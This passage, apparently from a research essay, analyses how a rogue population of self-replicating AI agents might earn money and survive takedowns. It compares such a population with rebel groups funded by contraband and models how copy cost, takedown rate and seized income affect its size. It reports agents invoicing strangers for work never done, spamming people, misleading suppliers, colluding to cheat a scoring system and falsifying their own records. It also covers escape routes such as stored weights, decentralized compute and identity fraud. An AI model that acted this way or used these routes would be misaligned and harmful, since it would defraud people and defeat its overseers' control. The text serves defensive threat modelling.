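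| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average loss per business | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $311 |

新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports that 15 AI-run businesses took in $698, or about 20 cents for every dollar they spent. GPT-6.2 Astra came first by selling nothing, having concluded that doing nothing would be the most profitable plan. Andon Labs attributed that conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

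These losses probably leave out most of the cost of running the models. Astra spent $65 per business on advertising, so only $24 of its average loss covered everything else. Running a model for 77 hours would cost more than that even at a dollar an hour. On the other hand, 77 hours is a very short time for a new business to find customers, and the rules banned unsolicited messages.

Agents that were free to send such messages did no better. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each got a computer, $300 and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. The models cost about $2,800 to run, or $5.56 per agent per hour, even though almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time. Qu and colleagues had complained that no comprehensive benchmark counted income and running costs together. This small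 test counted both, and the running costs were nearly eight times what the agents spent on their businesses.

### Competing with legal agents

Better models would reduce these losses, but they would also be available to everyone else. Let $p$ be the price of a job, $c$ the compute cost of one attempt and $s$ the share of attempts that a client accepts. A rogue agent has an extra cost $h$ per job for hiding, which covers things like false identities and the balances it loses when platforms close its accounts. Its profit per job is

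$$p - \frac{c}{s} - h$$

Legal agents with the same model don't pay the cost of hiding, $h$. If they compete until the price just covers their costs, then $p = c/s$ and the rogue agent loses $h$ on every job. For example, if an attempt costs $2 and half of attempts succeed, the price falls to $4, and a rogue agent that spends $1 per job on hiding loses $1 per job.

If the same agent ran on stolen compute, it would pay nothing for its attempts and keep $3 of the $4. But the price of a job in such a market is only as high as what the agent's legal competitors pay for compute, so freelance work, like mining, would earn no more from stolen compute than its rental price.

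An agent selling freelance work already competes with its own clients, who can use a model themselves. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, studied the spending of thousands of companies and found that those most dependent on online freelancers replaced each dollar of freelance spending with about 3 cents of spending on AI. At that rate, a client could replace a $200 freelance job with $6 of AI spending. The estimate leaves out staff time and other costs of using AI, and the figure was 30 cents for a group of companies less dependent on freelancers. Still, an agent that openly sells work a client could get from a chatbot cannot charge much more than the chatbot costs.

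Prices on Upwork have also fallen. In the first quarter of 2026, the average contract for generative AI and creative production paid 13 percent less than a year earlier, while the number of contracts rose 90 percent, according to 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Total spending on this work therefore rose by about 65 percent. Entry-level projects, which a new account would depend on, fell 29.3 percent in the first half of the year.

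Reputation, which might protect established freelancers from this competition, seems to be losing value. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, found that after ChatGPT's release, hiring in the jobs most exposed to AI depended more on price and less on workers' skills and experience. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, cheaper workers were winning 7.9 percent more contracts in these jobs by the end of the study period. This makes it easier for an unknown agent to enter the market but reduces what it can earn there.

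Simulations also suggest that agents would compete hard on price. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) simulated a job market in which models bid for work. When the agents could see the last round's winning prices, they undercut each other and prices kept falling. The model with the largest market share won its jobs at an average of 55 percent of the client's budget. Competition had a similar effect in Andon Labs' vending machine simulation, where GPT-6 Sol ended the year with $14,428 when it ran alone but $10,530 when two other models ran machines at the same location (*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026).

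One reason to doubt that competition would remove all the rent is that clients pay more for complicated projects. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-related projects on Upwork had budgets about 52 percent higher than other projects in the same category and month. These projects tend to combine several kinds of work into a finished product, which is still difficult for agents. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client, so it may overstate how well agents would do. Meanwhile, demand for content writing, which models do easily, fell more than twice as fast as demand on Upwork overall.

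The other reason is that one agent can do many jobs at once. A human freelancer with perfect reviews has to turn clients away when their hours run out, but an agent can start more copies of itself. In Chiu and colleagues' simulation, the agents with the best reputations took a disproportionate share of the work, especially when all the jobs were alike. A rogue population could in principle take that share, but it would lose its reviews if the platform closed its account.

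### Identity checks and accomplices

Freelance platforms commonly ask new workers for a government ID, and sometimes for a live video call. Anti-money-laundering laws require payment companies to identify the people behind a business. Cloud providers tend to care more about whether the customer can pay, so they often ask for a card and a phone number.

These checks make it harder for an agent to earn money than to spend it. Qu and colleagues note that a cryptocurrency wallet needs no verified name and that some services already accept cryptocurrency for model use and cloud computing. An agent with coins could buy compute without proving its identity, but an agent that wants clients on a large platform has to pass as a person or a company. We can learn little about this barrier from the business experiments, because Andon Labs opened the bank accounts for its agents.

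In RepliBench, the 2025 test by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, models could rent cloud servers but struggled to pass identity checks. Work by Air and colleagues in 2026, and by Zhou and Freeman, showed large advances in models' ability to copy themselves, but neither study measured whether a model could open an account in a false name. Better fake documents and video have probably made this easier since 2025, though platforms can also improve their checks.

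People have got past such checks on a large scale. North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs abroad under false identities to earn money for the state. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for helping them. Employers sent laptops to Chapman's home, where she kept them running so workers overseas could log in and appear to be in the United States. FBI agents found more than 90 laptops there. Over about three years, the scheme used 68 stolen identities to get work at more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million.

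That is about $83,000 a year per identity, while running an AI agent continuously costs about $8,700 a year ($168 a week). An agent that could do the same jobs would earn a lot of rent, but only because employers believed they were paying a skilled human. If it sold its work openly as software, it would have to compete with other software on price. Posing as a person keeps the price high, but turns legal work into fraud and gives the police a reason to look for the agent.

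The North Korean workers also depended on accomplices, including people like Chapman and brokers such as Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who supplied accounts on freelance and payment platforms in other people's names. US prosecutors said he managed about 871 such identities. One accomplice can serve dozens of workers, so a population of agents would not need many. But investigators can arrest accomplices, and the search of Chapman's home exposed dozens of jobs at once.

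Workers were also caught because of what they did after being hired. In 2024 the security company KnowBe4 hired a North Korean after four video interviews and a background check, and discovered the deception only when the new employee's laptop began loading malware. An AI agent that only did its job would be harder to detect.

### Payments between machines

An agent that could sell directly to other software might not need to pose as anyone. In 2025, the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a system for such sales. A program requests something from a website, such as data, and the site replies with a price. The program then sends a signed payment, usually in a stablecoin, and receives what it asked for. Neither side needs a card or a customer account.

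Google's AP2, also from 2025, has a human customer sign a digital record, called a mandate, that sets out what an agent may buy. The seller and the payment company can check the mandate. A rogue agent has no customer to sign for it, so it would have to forge or steal a mandate. If most sellers came to expect mandates, AP2 would make it harder for rogue agents to transact, while x402 makes it easier for any agent with a wallet. Even with x402, a stablecoin's issuer can freeze the agent's balance.

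Websites where agents hire other agents appeared in early 2026. Chiu and colleagues say these sites have low barriers to entry, limited verification and very basic reputation systems. A rogue agent could probably join one easily, but so could any other agent, and the buyers are programs that can compare prices instantly. Competition is therefore likely to keep pay lowest on the sites that are easiest to join.

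### A small but steady income

Legal work might still be the most dependable of the four sources of income, because other people have little reason to stop it. A client who got a good translation at a fair price has nothing to report to the police. Platforms earn a commission on each job, so they have no obvious reason to expel a reliable worker. As legally operated agents become common, a rogue agent doing the same work will also be harder to identify.

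A population of agents could survive on a small profit if few of its copies were taken down. If a new copy costs $100 to set up, a population that loses 1 percent of its copies each week needs a surplus of only $1 per copy per week to replace them. Quiet work that pays slightly more than it costs could keep the population going for years, while a more profitable crime might attract enough attention to destroy the population.

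Freelance income would also be steadier than income from theft. A thief who succeeds on average once in 500 attempts has a 37 percent chance of getting nothing from the next 500. At Fable 5's success rate on freelance projects, an agent would have about a 3 percent chance of failing 20 times in a row. An agent without savings can survive more easily on steady small payments than on rare large ones.

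This argument assumes that the agents would stay within the law, but several have not done so even in tests. When email providers blocked one of Bottleneck Labs' agents for sending too many messages, it instead invoiced strangers for more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Another collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them until a user complained publicly. In the vending simulation, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories to mislead suppliers. Agents that behave like this harm people, which leads to complaints, refunds and closed accounts.

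## Whether easy money would make AI populations hard to eliminate

Some rebel groups that sell drugs or gems have fought for decades against much stronger governments. An AI population with a good income might be just as hard to eliminate, but the comparison depends on three claims:

1. Wars last longer when rebels earn money from contraband.
2. They last longer because the money keeps the weaker side alive.
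3. Money would keep a population of AI agents alive in the same way.

Contraband means goods that rebels produce or trade illegally, such as cocaine, opium and smuggled diamonds. It overlaps heavily with lootable resources.

### How long contraband wars last

In *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, Fearon (2004) compared 128 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. Rebels relied heavily on contraband in 17 of them, including wars in Colombia, Angola and Burma. The estimated median length of these 17 wars was 28.1 years, compared with 6.0 years for the rest. The means were 48.2 and 8.8 years.

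Ten of the 17 wars were still going on when the data ended, so Fearon had to estimate how long they would last. This partly explains the very high mean. The gap narrows after allowing for other features of the wars, such as whether they began with a coup. Wars with contraband then last about 2.6 times as long, averaging 25 years instead of 10. With so few cases, the true average for wars with contraband could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 50 years.

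Fearon looked for features that unusually long or short wars had in common and then tested them on the same wars. This can make a chance pattern look convincing, and Fearon writes that it would have been better to set some wars aside as a check. Long wars might also lead to contraband income, rather than the reverse, because any rebel group that survives long enough may eventually move into the drug trade.

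Conrad, Greene and colleagues (2019) used more detailed data in *Rebel Natural Resource Exploitation and Conflict Duration*. For each year of 195 conflicts between 1990 and 2009, they recorded whether the rebels earned significant money from natural resources and how they did it. Conflicts with such income lasted 5.71 years on average, and those without it lasted 2.9 years.

How the rebels earned the money also mattered. Conrad and colleagues distinguish smuggling (moving goods or protecting people who do) from extortion (using force to take income from production). Conflicts in which rebels smuggled lasted 6.14 years on average. When the analysis included both methods, smuggling made a conflict about 41 percent less likely to end in a given year, while extortion had no statistically significant effect. In a separate analysis, each additional resource that rebels smuggled lowered the chance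 of the conflict ending in a given year by about 31 percent.

Smuggling is harder for a government to shut down by retaking territory than mining is, because smugglers can change their routes and goods. When government troops and peacekeepers recaptured northern Mali in 2013, al-Qaeda's branch in the region moved its smuggling elsewhere. Conrad and colleagues count rebel control of the diamond fields in Sierra Leone and Angola as extortion, although these are the standard examples of lootable wealth. How easily income can be moved may therefore matter more for prolonging a war than how easily it can be extracted. This would favor AI agents, since most online income has no fixed location for a government to occupy.

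Groups that last longer might have more time to learn smuggling. Conrad and colleagues reply that they would also have more time to take up extortion, and that comparing smugglers with otherwise similar groups gave the same result. This makes reverse causation less likely, but a talent for hiding, which would be difficult to measure, could help a group both smuggle and survive.

The evidence that resources start wars is weaker. In 2000 the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler reported that a country's exports of primary commodities, such as crops and oil, were the strongest single influence on its risk of civil war. In *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, Fearon (2005) analyzed their data year by year instead of in five-year periods. This restored 16 of the 27 outbreaks that Collier and Hoeffler had left out for lack of data, and the effect largely disappeared. Fearon still thinks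 that better funding for rebels makes war more likely, but the export figures are a poor measure of that funding because they leave out gems and drugs.

Drugs may also contribute to war without paying for a rebellion. Researchers who allowed for war and lootable resources affecting each other found little evidence that these resources start wars by funding rebels. They found instead that drug production weakened governments, which made war more likely. These results concern how wars begin, so they don't contradict the findings on how long wars last. But they suggest checking whether a resource contributes to war by funding rebels or by weakening the state, since only the first is likely to apply to rogue agents.

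### Survival or failed peace deals

Fearon himself argues that contraband wars last long because they are hard to settle. Suppose rebels earn $30 million a year from smuggling while they fight. They will accept peace only if it gives them more than that. A weak government might agree, but once it recovers, it could save over $30 million a year by breaking the deal, and the rebels know this. The more they earn during the war, the more the government must offer and the less they can trust the offer.

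This explanation requires two sides that could both gain from a deal, so it would not apply to agents that defenders simply want to shut down. The comparison with AI works only if money prolongs wars by helping rebels survive.

Conrad and colleagues' results are more consistent with smuggling income helping rebels survive than with it preventing peace deals. Smuggling had no significant effect on the chance that a conflict ended in a peace agreement or in victory for either side, but it made conflicts less likely to fade out, defined as falling below 25 battle deaths in a year. If smuggling income mainly prevented peace deals, we would expect fewer conflicts with smuggling to end in a peace agreement.

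Ross (2004), in *How Do Natural Resources Influence Civil War?*, examined 13 recent wars in which resources were most likely to have played a part. According to Conrad and colleagues, the cases suggest that resources can prolong a war, but only if the weaker side controls them. Collier, Hoeffler and Söderbom (2004), in *On the Duration of Civil War*, found that wars ended sooner when the prices of a country's export commodities fell. They concluded that the evidence fits the idea of rebellion as a business that makes money during the war, but not as an investment that pays off afterward.

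According to a GSDRC research summary, rebels may fight for a long time over resources they cannot yet exploit if the eventual prize is large enough. They may even sell the rights to future production. An AI agent would find it much harder to raise money this way, because a hosting company is unlikely to accept a share of future thefts as payment.

*Fuelling Rebellion* (2019) reports that wars became shorter when weaker rebel groups turned to piracy, which contradicts the survival explanation. That explanation has reasonable support for smuggling, but it does not seem to hold for every kind of income.

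### A model of an AI population

A simple model can show when income would keep an AI population going. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose $N$ copies compete for opportunities worth at most $M$ dollars a day in total, and defenders seize a share $s$ of what the copies earn. Each copy's daily income is

$$\frac{M(1-s)}{N+K}$$

The number $K$ sets how soon crowding reduces income. We can think of it as the number of outside competitors, each as capable as one copy.

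Running a copy costs $c$ a day. Defenders shut down a share $d$ of the copies each day, which is the takedown rate, and a new copy costs $k$ to set up. The population therefore needs $c + kd$ per copy per day to pay for its compute and replace its losses. It grows when copies earn more than this and shrinks when they earn less, so it settles at

$$N^* = \frac{M(1-s)}{c + kd} - K$$

If the result is zero or less, the population dies out.

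Let $M$ be $1,000,000, $K$ 1,000, $c$ $50 and $d$ 5 percent. If a new copy costs $200 and defenders seize nothing, each copy needs $60 a day, and the population settles at about 15,667. The table compares this with other set-up costs and with two ways of fighting the population:

| Cost of a new copy | No change | Takedown rate doubled | Half of income seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 15,667 | 13,286 | 7,333 |
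| $2,000 | 5,667 | 3,000 | 2,333 |
| $10,000 | 818 | Dies out | Dies out |
| $20,000 | Dies out | Dies out | Dies out |

When new copies are cheap, doubling the rate of shutdowns reduces the population by only 15 percent, because replacements cost each copy $10 a day and doubling that raises its expenses by just a sixth. Seizing half the income reduces the population by 53 percent. To eliminate the population with only one of these methods, defenders would have to either shut down copies after about five hours on average or seize 94 percent of their income.

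Takedowns are much more effective when copies are expensive. Identity checks at cloud companies, the loss of established accounts, and anything else that adds to the cost of starting again raise $k$. More income makes takedowns less effective. With ten times as much money available, the population would survive with about 8,500 members even if each copy cost $20,000. In this model, both easy money and cheap replacements make a population harder to eliminate.

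Takedowns matter far more if copies run on stolen machines, because replacing lost copies is then the population's only expense. If $c$ is zero and a new copy still costs $200 to set up, the population settles at 99,000, and doubling the takedown rate cuts it to 49,000.

Defenders can also reduce $M$ by fixing software flaws or warning people about scams. Halving $M$ has the same effect as seizing half the income. Seizing about half may be realistic for very large thefts, such as the one from Binance, but less so for many small thefts that nobody investigates.

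Competitors could have a similar effect. If another 15,667 outsiders took up the same work, income would fall to $60 per earner even without any rogue copies. Any copies that then joined would earn less than the $60 each needs. But if the work is fraud, this would only replace one group of criminals with another.

The results also depend on the assumption that defenders shut down a constant share of copies. In the first case in the table, that share is 5 percent, or about 783 copies a day. If defenders could instead shut down 783 copies a day regardless of the population's size, a population of fewer than about 200 copies would lose members faster than it could buy new ones, and would die out. A larger one would grow to the same 15,667. This resembles the strong Allee effect that Crawley and Tanaka describe, and it gives defenders a good reason to act early.

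The model assumes that a first copy already exists. Air and colleagues report that AISI has so far seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even though measured ability rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

### Servers that pay their own rent

In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) built a program that rents a server, pays for it in Bitcoin and sets up copies of itself. A seedbox is a server that shares files with other computers. The program follows fixed rules and contains no AI model. Every 12 hours, it checks its funds and decides whether to extend its lease or start a new server. If it is about to run out of money, it sends what is left to the server with the most money that it can find.

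Dogariu and Pouwelse tested the program on simulated versions of the Bitcoin network and a server rental company. Each server cost €98 for 30 days. In one test, they gave the first server €10,000 and no income. The program copied itself until it was running on 33 servers within 25 days, but all of them had expired by day 153. Without copying, the same money would have kept a single server running for more than eight years.

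In another test, the servers received regular payments. The fleet was still running after 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. It had between 40 and 80 servers for most of that time. About 160 of its 270 servers had lived for less than 80 days, but a few with large savings started enough new servers to replace the rest. The population could last much longer than most of its members, as rebel groups do when they keep finding recruits.

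However, the test conditions were very favorable. Dogariu and Pouwelse set total payments at ten times the rent because the test network lost about half of them. Payments also grew with the number of servers, so the servers did not compete for income, and nobody tried to shut them down. The simulation paused all payments when the fleet reached 60 servers because the computer running it could not handle many more. The test is good evidence that the copying and payments work, but it does not show how large a real population would become or whether it could earn its rent.

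Each server also passed on to its copies a setting, with small random changes, for how much money to keep in reserve before starting a copy. When payments were coming in, servers that kept smaller reserves reproduced about 50 percent faster than those that kept larger ones. They also died slightly less often when payments stopped, probably because the pauses were short. If a real population also shifted toward smaller reserves while payments were coming in, it might have little saved when a long interruption came.

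The fleet had two obvious weak points. Every server was rented from the same company, so a price rise there would have slowed copying everywhere. Every server also installed updates from the same online source without checking who had written them, so anyone who gained access to that source could have taken over the whole fleet. A rogue population would need several suppliers and a safer way to update its code, which would add to its costs.

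### Copies in storage

Copies stop without compute, so a running population is very sensitive to interruptions in income. But the model's weights can stay in storage at almost no cost. Dogariu and Pouwelse put commercial storage at €20 to €25 per terabyte per month, so the 119-gigabyte model that Air and colleagues' agents copied would cost about €3 a month to store. A year of storage would cost less than one day of running costs in the population model.

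Rebels can also lie low. Fearon describes conflicts, such as the one in the southern Philippines, where several years may pass with little killing and no peace treaty, so it is hard to say whether the war has ended. But waiting rebels grow older and find other work, while an AI's stored weights don't change.

A stored model can't restart itself, so a person or another program has to start it. A small server could do this, and the seedbox test suggests that modest savings could keep one running for years. Defenders who stopped every running copy might therefore see the population return once they relaxed. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that even if only a limited group had received a model's weights, verifying that nobody had copied them further would be extremely difficult.

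A model that waits in storage may still earn much less when it restarts, even with the same abilities. In the meantime, competitors get better models, developers fix the flaws it could have exploited, and companies close its accounts.

### Who can switch off the machines

Mainstream cryptocurrency researchers now discuss AI agents that nobody can stop. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI agents with cryptocurrency and decentralized systems. The survey, by a group of university and industry researchers called the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, leaves open which of these threats are realistic and how to counter them.

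Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the network level. But Allen and colleagues argue that a wallet alone does not make an agent autonomous, because whoever administers its servers can still shut them down. Special hardware can hide a program and its data from the machine's owner, so a hosting company might not know it was hosting a rogue agent, though it could still turn off the machine.

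Decentralized computing networks, which spread work across many owners' machines, might leave no single administrator who could do this. Allen and colleagues find that the costs of these networks still need to be rigorously compared with those of centralized ones. Higher costs could shrink the population more than takedowns do. In the population model, if the copies moved to a network where nobody could shut them down but each cost $100 a day to run instead of $50, the population would settle at 9,000, compared with the 15,667 it could support on cheaper servers with regular takedowns.

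AI safety researchers also disagree about how much hardware rogue agents could hold. Some argue that crime is hard to prevent but payments for compute are relatively easy to stop, and that a population becomes easier to detect as it grows. Others reply that many processors are in private hands, that some companies rent out powerful servers with very few identity checks, and that it would be hard to find every part of a population split into hundreds of independent groups. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* supports part of this argument, concluding that no party could enforce a shutdown across a whole rogue population.

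The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a population can be hard to eliminate without being large. Even researchers who expect an AI population to survive a concerted effort to eliminate it don't claim that it could hold 5 percent of the world's AI processors. The 15,667 copies in the model would spend enough to rent about 8,000 to 13,000 H100s, a tiny share of the millions of comparable processors that Nvidia has sold.

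The size of the AI model matters too. A model with 10 terabytes of weights might need 160 H100s, which would cost about $9,600 to $15,400 a day to rent at $2.50 to $4 an hour each. Those processors could run many copies at once, but defenders who found them would stop every copy that depended on them, and the population could not start again for $200. A smaller model would be easier to hide and replace but would probably earn less. According to *The Closing Window*, even a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely be small enough to run on a cluster of computers that nobody monitors.

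If ordinary takedowns failed, governments would have few good options. *The Closing Window* cites a RAND report that examined extreme measures, including shutting down the global internet and using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics. Governments are unlikely to take such measures to remove a few thousand AI copies that commit minor fraud. Conrad and colleagues make a similar point about civil wars, where a government may not feel threatened enough to end a small rebellion in a remote region. An AI population might likewise last for years because eliminating it would do more harm than leaving it alone.

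## Whether easy money would make AI populations undisciplined or divided

Weinstein (2007) argues in *Inside Rebellion* that rebel groups that start out with plenty of money tend to attract undisciplined members who abuse civilians. AI agents are copied rather than recruited, so this could not happen to a rogue AI population in the same way. But money could still change which copies multiply and whether they obey a central authority.

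### Whom money attracts

Weinstein starts with what a rebel leader has to offer. Some leaders have money from natural resources, crime or a foreign patron. Others have only social ties, such as a shared religion, ethnic group or ideology. The argument then has five steps:

1. Potential recruits differ. "Investors" believe in the cause and will accept hardship now for a reward after victory, while "consumers" want a quick gain.
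2. Recruits know which kind they are, but leaders can't tell them apart.
3. A leader with money can pay at once, which attracts consumers.
4. A leader without money can only make promises. People who share the leader's beliefs or background may trust these promises, but consumers stay away.
5. A group full of consumers has to tolerate looting to keep its members. Looting turns civilians against the group, which responds with more violence.

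In an earlier article, *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment* (2005), Weinstein called this a rebel "resource curse". The book tests the idea on four groups, using interviews with nearly 200 combatants and civilians:

| Group | Main support | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| National Resistance Army, Uganda | Ethnic ties | Selective |
| Renamo, Mozambique | A foreign patron | Indiscriminate, with rebels responsible for the vast majority of killings |
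| Shining Path, Peru | Ideology | Selective, with no significant difference between rebel and state killings |
| Shining Path's Upper Huallaga committee | The drug trade | Selective at first, later indiscriminate, with rebels killing more people than the state |

The comparison within Peru is the most informative, because both groups belonged to the same movement and fought the same government. "Selective" violence could still be extensive. The Shining Path killed people as a strategy, and the war in Peru caused about 69,000 deaths.

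Weinstein limits the theory to rebels who want to take over a state. These rebels expect to deal with the same civilians repeatedly, which gives them a reason to show restraint. A rogue AI population that only wanted to keep running might have no such reason, whether it was rich or poor.

A group with bad recruits can still be disciplined. Lidow (2008) points out in *Feeding Civil War* that police forces and armies also attract people with the wrong motives, yet many control them through pay, punishment and training.

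### When money strengthens a group

*Organizing Insurgency* (Staniland, 2012) argues that money can even improve discipline. Several rebel groups in Kashmir received substantial funding and training from Pakistan between 1988 and 2003, but some were much more disciplined than others. Staniland attributes the difference to the social networks each group grew out of. Groups whose leaders already trusted each other could put the money to use, while groups with weak ties tended to fall into infighting.

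Staniland later distinguished ties among leaders from ties between leaders and local communities. He calls a group with both "integrated" and a group with neither "fragmented". Fotini Christia objects in a review that outsiders may be able to classify a group only after the war (McAllister, Christia and colleagues, 2015, *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 16*). Defenders facing a rogue AI population would have a similar problem, since they might see its payments and attacks without knowing which agents gave the orders.

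For copies of an AI agent, the closest equivalent to prior ties is a common origin. Copies of one model start with the same abilities and tendencies, and they may share memories. If Staniland is right, a population descended from one agent should handle sudden wealth better than a coalition of unrelated agents. But a common origin guarantees only that the copies are similar, and two identical agents still have a conflict if each wants the same $1,000 for itself.

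### Copies instead of recruits

Most of the steps in Weinstein's argument fail for exact copies, because there are no applicants whom money could attract. A coordinating agent can also test a new copy before giving it any work.

The closest thing to AI agents joining a group of strangers happened in July 2026, during the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so they worked together to find a way to cheat the scoring system.

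The agents organized themselves without pay. When the agent that founded the message board ran low on computing budget, it passed its work to a successor with more, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The successor sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Agents also agreed on signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other's work, but some disputes still escalated into conflict.

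Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that others could learn from. In Weinstein's terms, they seem to have behaved more like investors than consumers. However, the sacrifice was often small. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) notes that the investigation also documented refusals and restraint by some agents. The incident is good evidence that agents can cooperate without wages or a human leader. But these agents had no income, so it is little evidence of whether agents would share income that each could keep.

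### Selection for earning

Money could still change a population's aims if some copies multiply faster than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, lists three conditions for natural selection, and all three could hold among rogue agents:

- **Variation:** copies differ, for example in their instructions or memories.
- **Inheritance:** new copies keep these differences.
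- **Unequal growth:** some kinds of copy produce more new copies than others.

Suppose a population's original aim is to spread a political message, which costs money. Copies that spend a fifth of their surplus on the message grow by 8 percent a week. A few copies drop the message and put everything into new copies, so they grow by 10 percent. If $x_t$ is the share of pure earners after $t$ weeks, then

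$$\frac{x_t}{1-x_t}=\frac{x_0}{1-x_0}\left(\frac{1.10}{1.08}\right)^t$$

Starting from 1 percent, the pure earners become half the population after about 250 weeks, or nearly five years. If the others spend half their surplus on the message instead of a fifth, they grow by only 5 percent a week, and the pure earners reach half in about 99 weeks. This can happen without any copy deciding that money matters more than the message. The conflict would not arise if the original aim were simply to make money.

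*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which this kind of drift occurred. The researchers gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. Each earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong, and paid one unit for every token it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose instructions were rewritten from those of one of the five most profitable agents.

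Accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent, while the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. The surviving instructions were to answer without showing any reasoning, which saved money but produced wrong answers. In 8 of 10 runs, every agent remaining at the end descended from a single founder. Accuracy did not change significantly when the researchers replaced agents at random instead, and it rose to 94 percent when they charged for wrong answers rather than tokens.

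The agents didn't know the payment rules and received no feedback, so they could not have pursued profit deliberately. Selection had worked against their original instructions, which were to answer arithmetic questions. But Pilgrim and colleagues built all three conditions into the experiment, including a request to vary the instructions each time. They showed that selection can change a population of agents quickly, not that a rogue population would meet those conditions.

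### Exact copies and internal checks

A population could prevent this drift by copying everything exactly, including instructions, and never letting copies change. But then it could not learn from experience, because an agent that found a better way to earn money could not pass it on. HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, notes that AI systems could pass on traits they acquire and improve by design rather than through random mutation. This would speed up adaptation and could also speed up drift.

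A more practical defense is for copies to check each other and shut down those that have drifted. The checks would not have to be very effective. In the example with 8 and 10 percent growth, removing just over 1.8 percent of the pure earners each week would stop their share from rising:

$$1-\frac{1.08}{1.10}\approx 0.018$$

If the gap were between 5 and 10 percent, the checks would have to remove about 4.5 percent a week. Copies might make this difficult by hiding what they are doing. In the OpenAI incident, agents developed ways to falsify records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

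Checking also earns no money directly. *Economy of Minds* (2026) describes an experimental economy of AI agents in which those whose work led to rewards accumulated wealth and were more likely to leave descendants. In the run it describes, agents that carried out tasks had long lines of descendants, while planners and literature researchers had comparatively few descendants. A rogue population that let each copy keep its earnings might likewise end up with too few checkers unless it paid them from a common fund.

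But selection doesn't always favor the greediest copies. Brennan and colleagues describe a population in which all copies face the same conditions. In 80 percent of generations, only copies that pursue the task reproduce, and in the other 20 percent, only copies that follow a rule of conduct do. If every copy always pursues the task, the population dies out the first time conduct matters, so it has about a 1 percent chance of lasting 20 generations. The population grows fastest in the long run if 80 percent of its copies pursue the task and 20 percent follow the rule.

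If police or companies occasionally removed every copy involved in crime, a mixed population could outlast one made up only of criminals. This result depends on the model's harsh assumption that copies that make the wrong choice leave no descendants. Brennan and colleagues also find that rules learned from experience can wear away when agents later get rewards only for completing tasks, though more experience slows this. A built-in prohibition lasts, but later experience can't correct it if it is mistaken.

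Researchers disagree about how likely natural selection is to shape AI. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry separate "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which that control erodes. They expect cheating and deception in ecosystem scenarios. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry and Friederich are more skeptical about selfish AI, but agree that superintelligent systems could be gravely dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human supervision. A rogue population would already lack human supervision, so much of their reassurance would not apply to it, even if its agents were far from superintelligent.

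### Income that commanders can keep

A rebel movement can also split because of who collects the money. Lidow distinguishes income that the leader manages directly from income that commanders raise in their own areas. A leader who hands out the money can threaten to cut off a disobedient commander, but the threat is much weaker if the commander can tax a local market or sell loot.

Suppose a commander makes $10,000 a month and sends $4,000 to the leader, who provides weapons worth $3,000 in return. The commander would be $1,000 a month better off leaving, unless the leader can punish desertion or the commander believes in the cause. A local income therefore makes it easier for a commander to disobey and, eventually, to form a separate group.

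Lidow compares two rebel groups that held the same Liberian town, Madina, ten years apart. The NPFL, whose leader controlled most of its resources, allowed a busy market there in 1992. LURD, which depended more on what its commanders could raise locally, looted the town in 2002 and forced residents to carry goods to the border. Even the NPFL's soldiers often robbed people on the roads outside town, where their superiors had more trouble watching them.

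An earlier study by Staniland, *Explaining Cohesion, Fragmentation, and Control in Insurgent Groups*, likewise finds that support from foreign states and emigrant communities tends to strengthen central control. But Renamo had a foreign patron and was still extremely abusive. Central control of money may let leaders impose discipline if they want to.

### Three ways to hold the money

An AI population would have to decide who holds its money. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements. With independent wallets, each copy keeps everything it earns. With a shared wallet, all copies pay into and draw from the same fund. In the third arrangement, each copy has a private wallet but pays part of its surplus as a tax into a second wallet.

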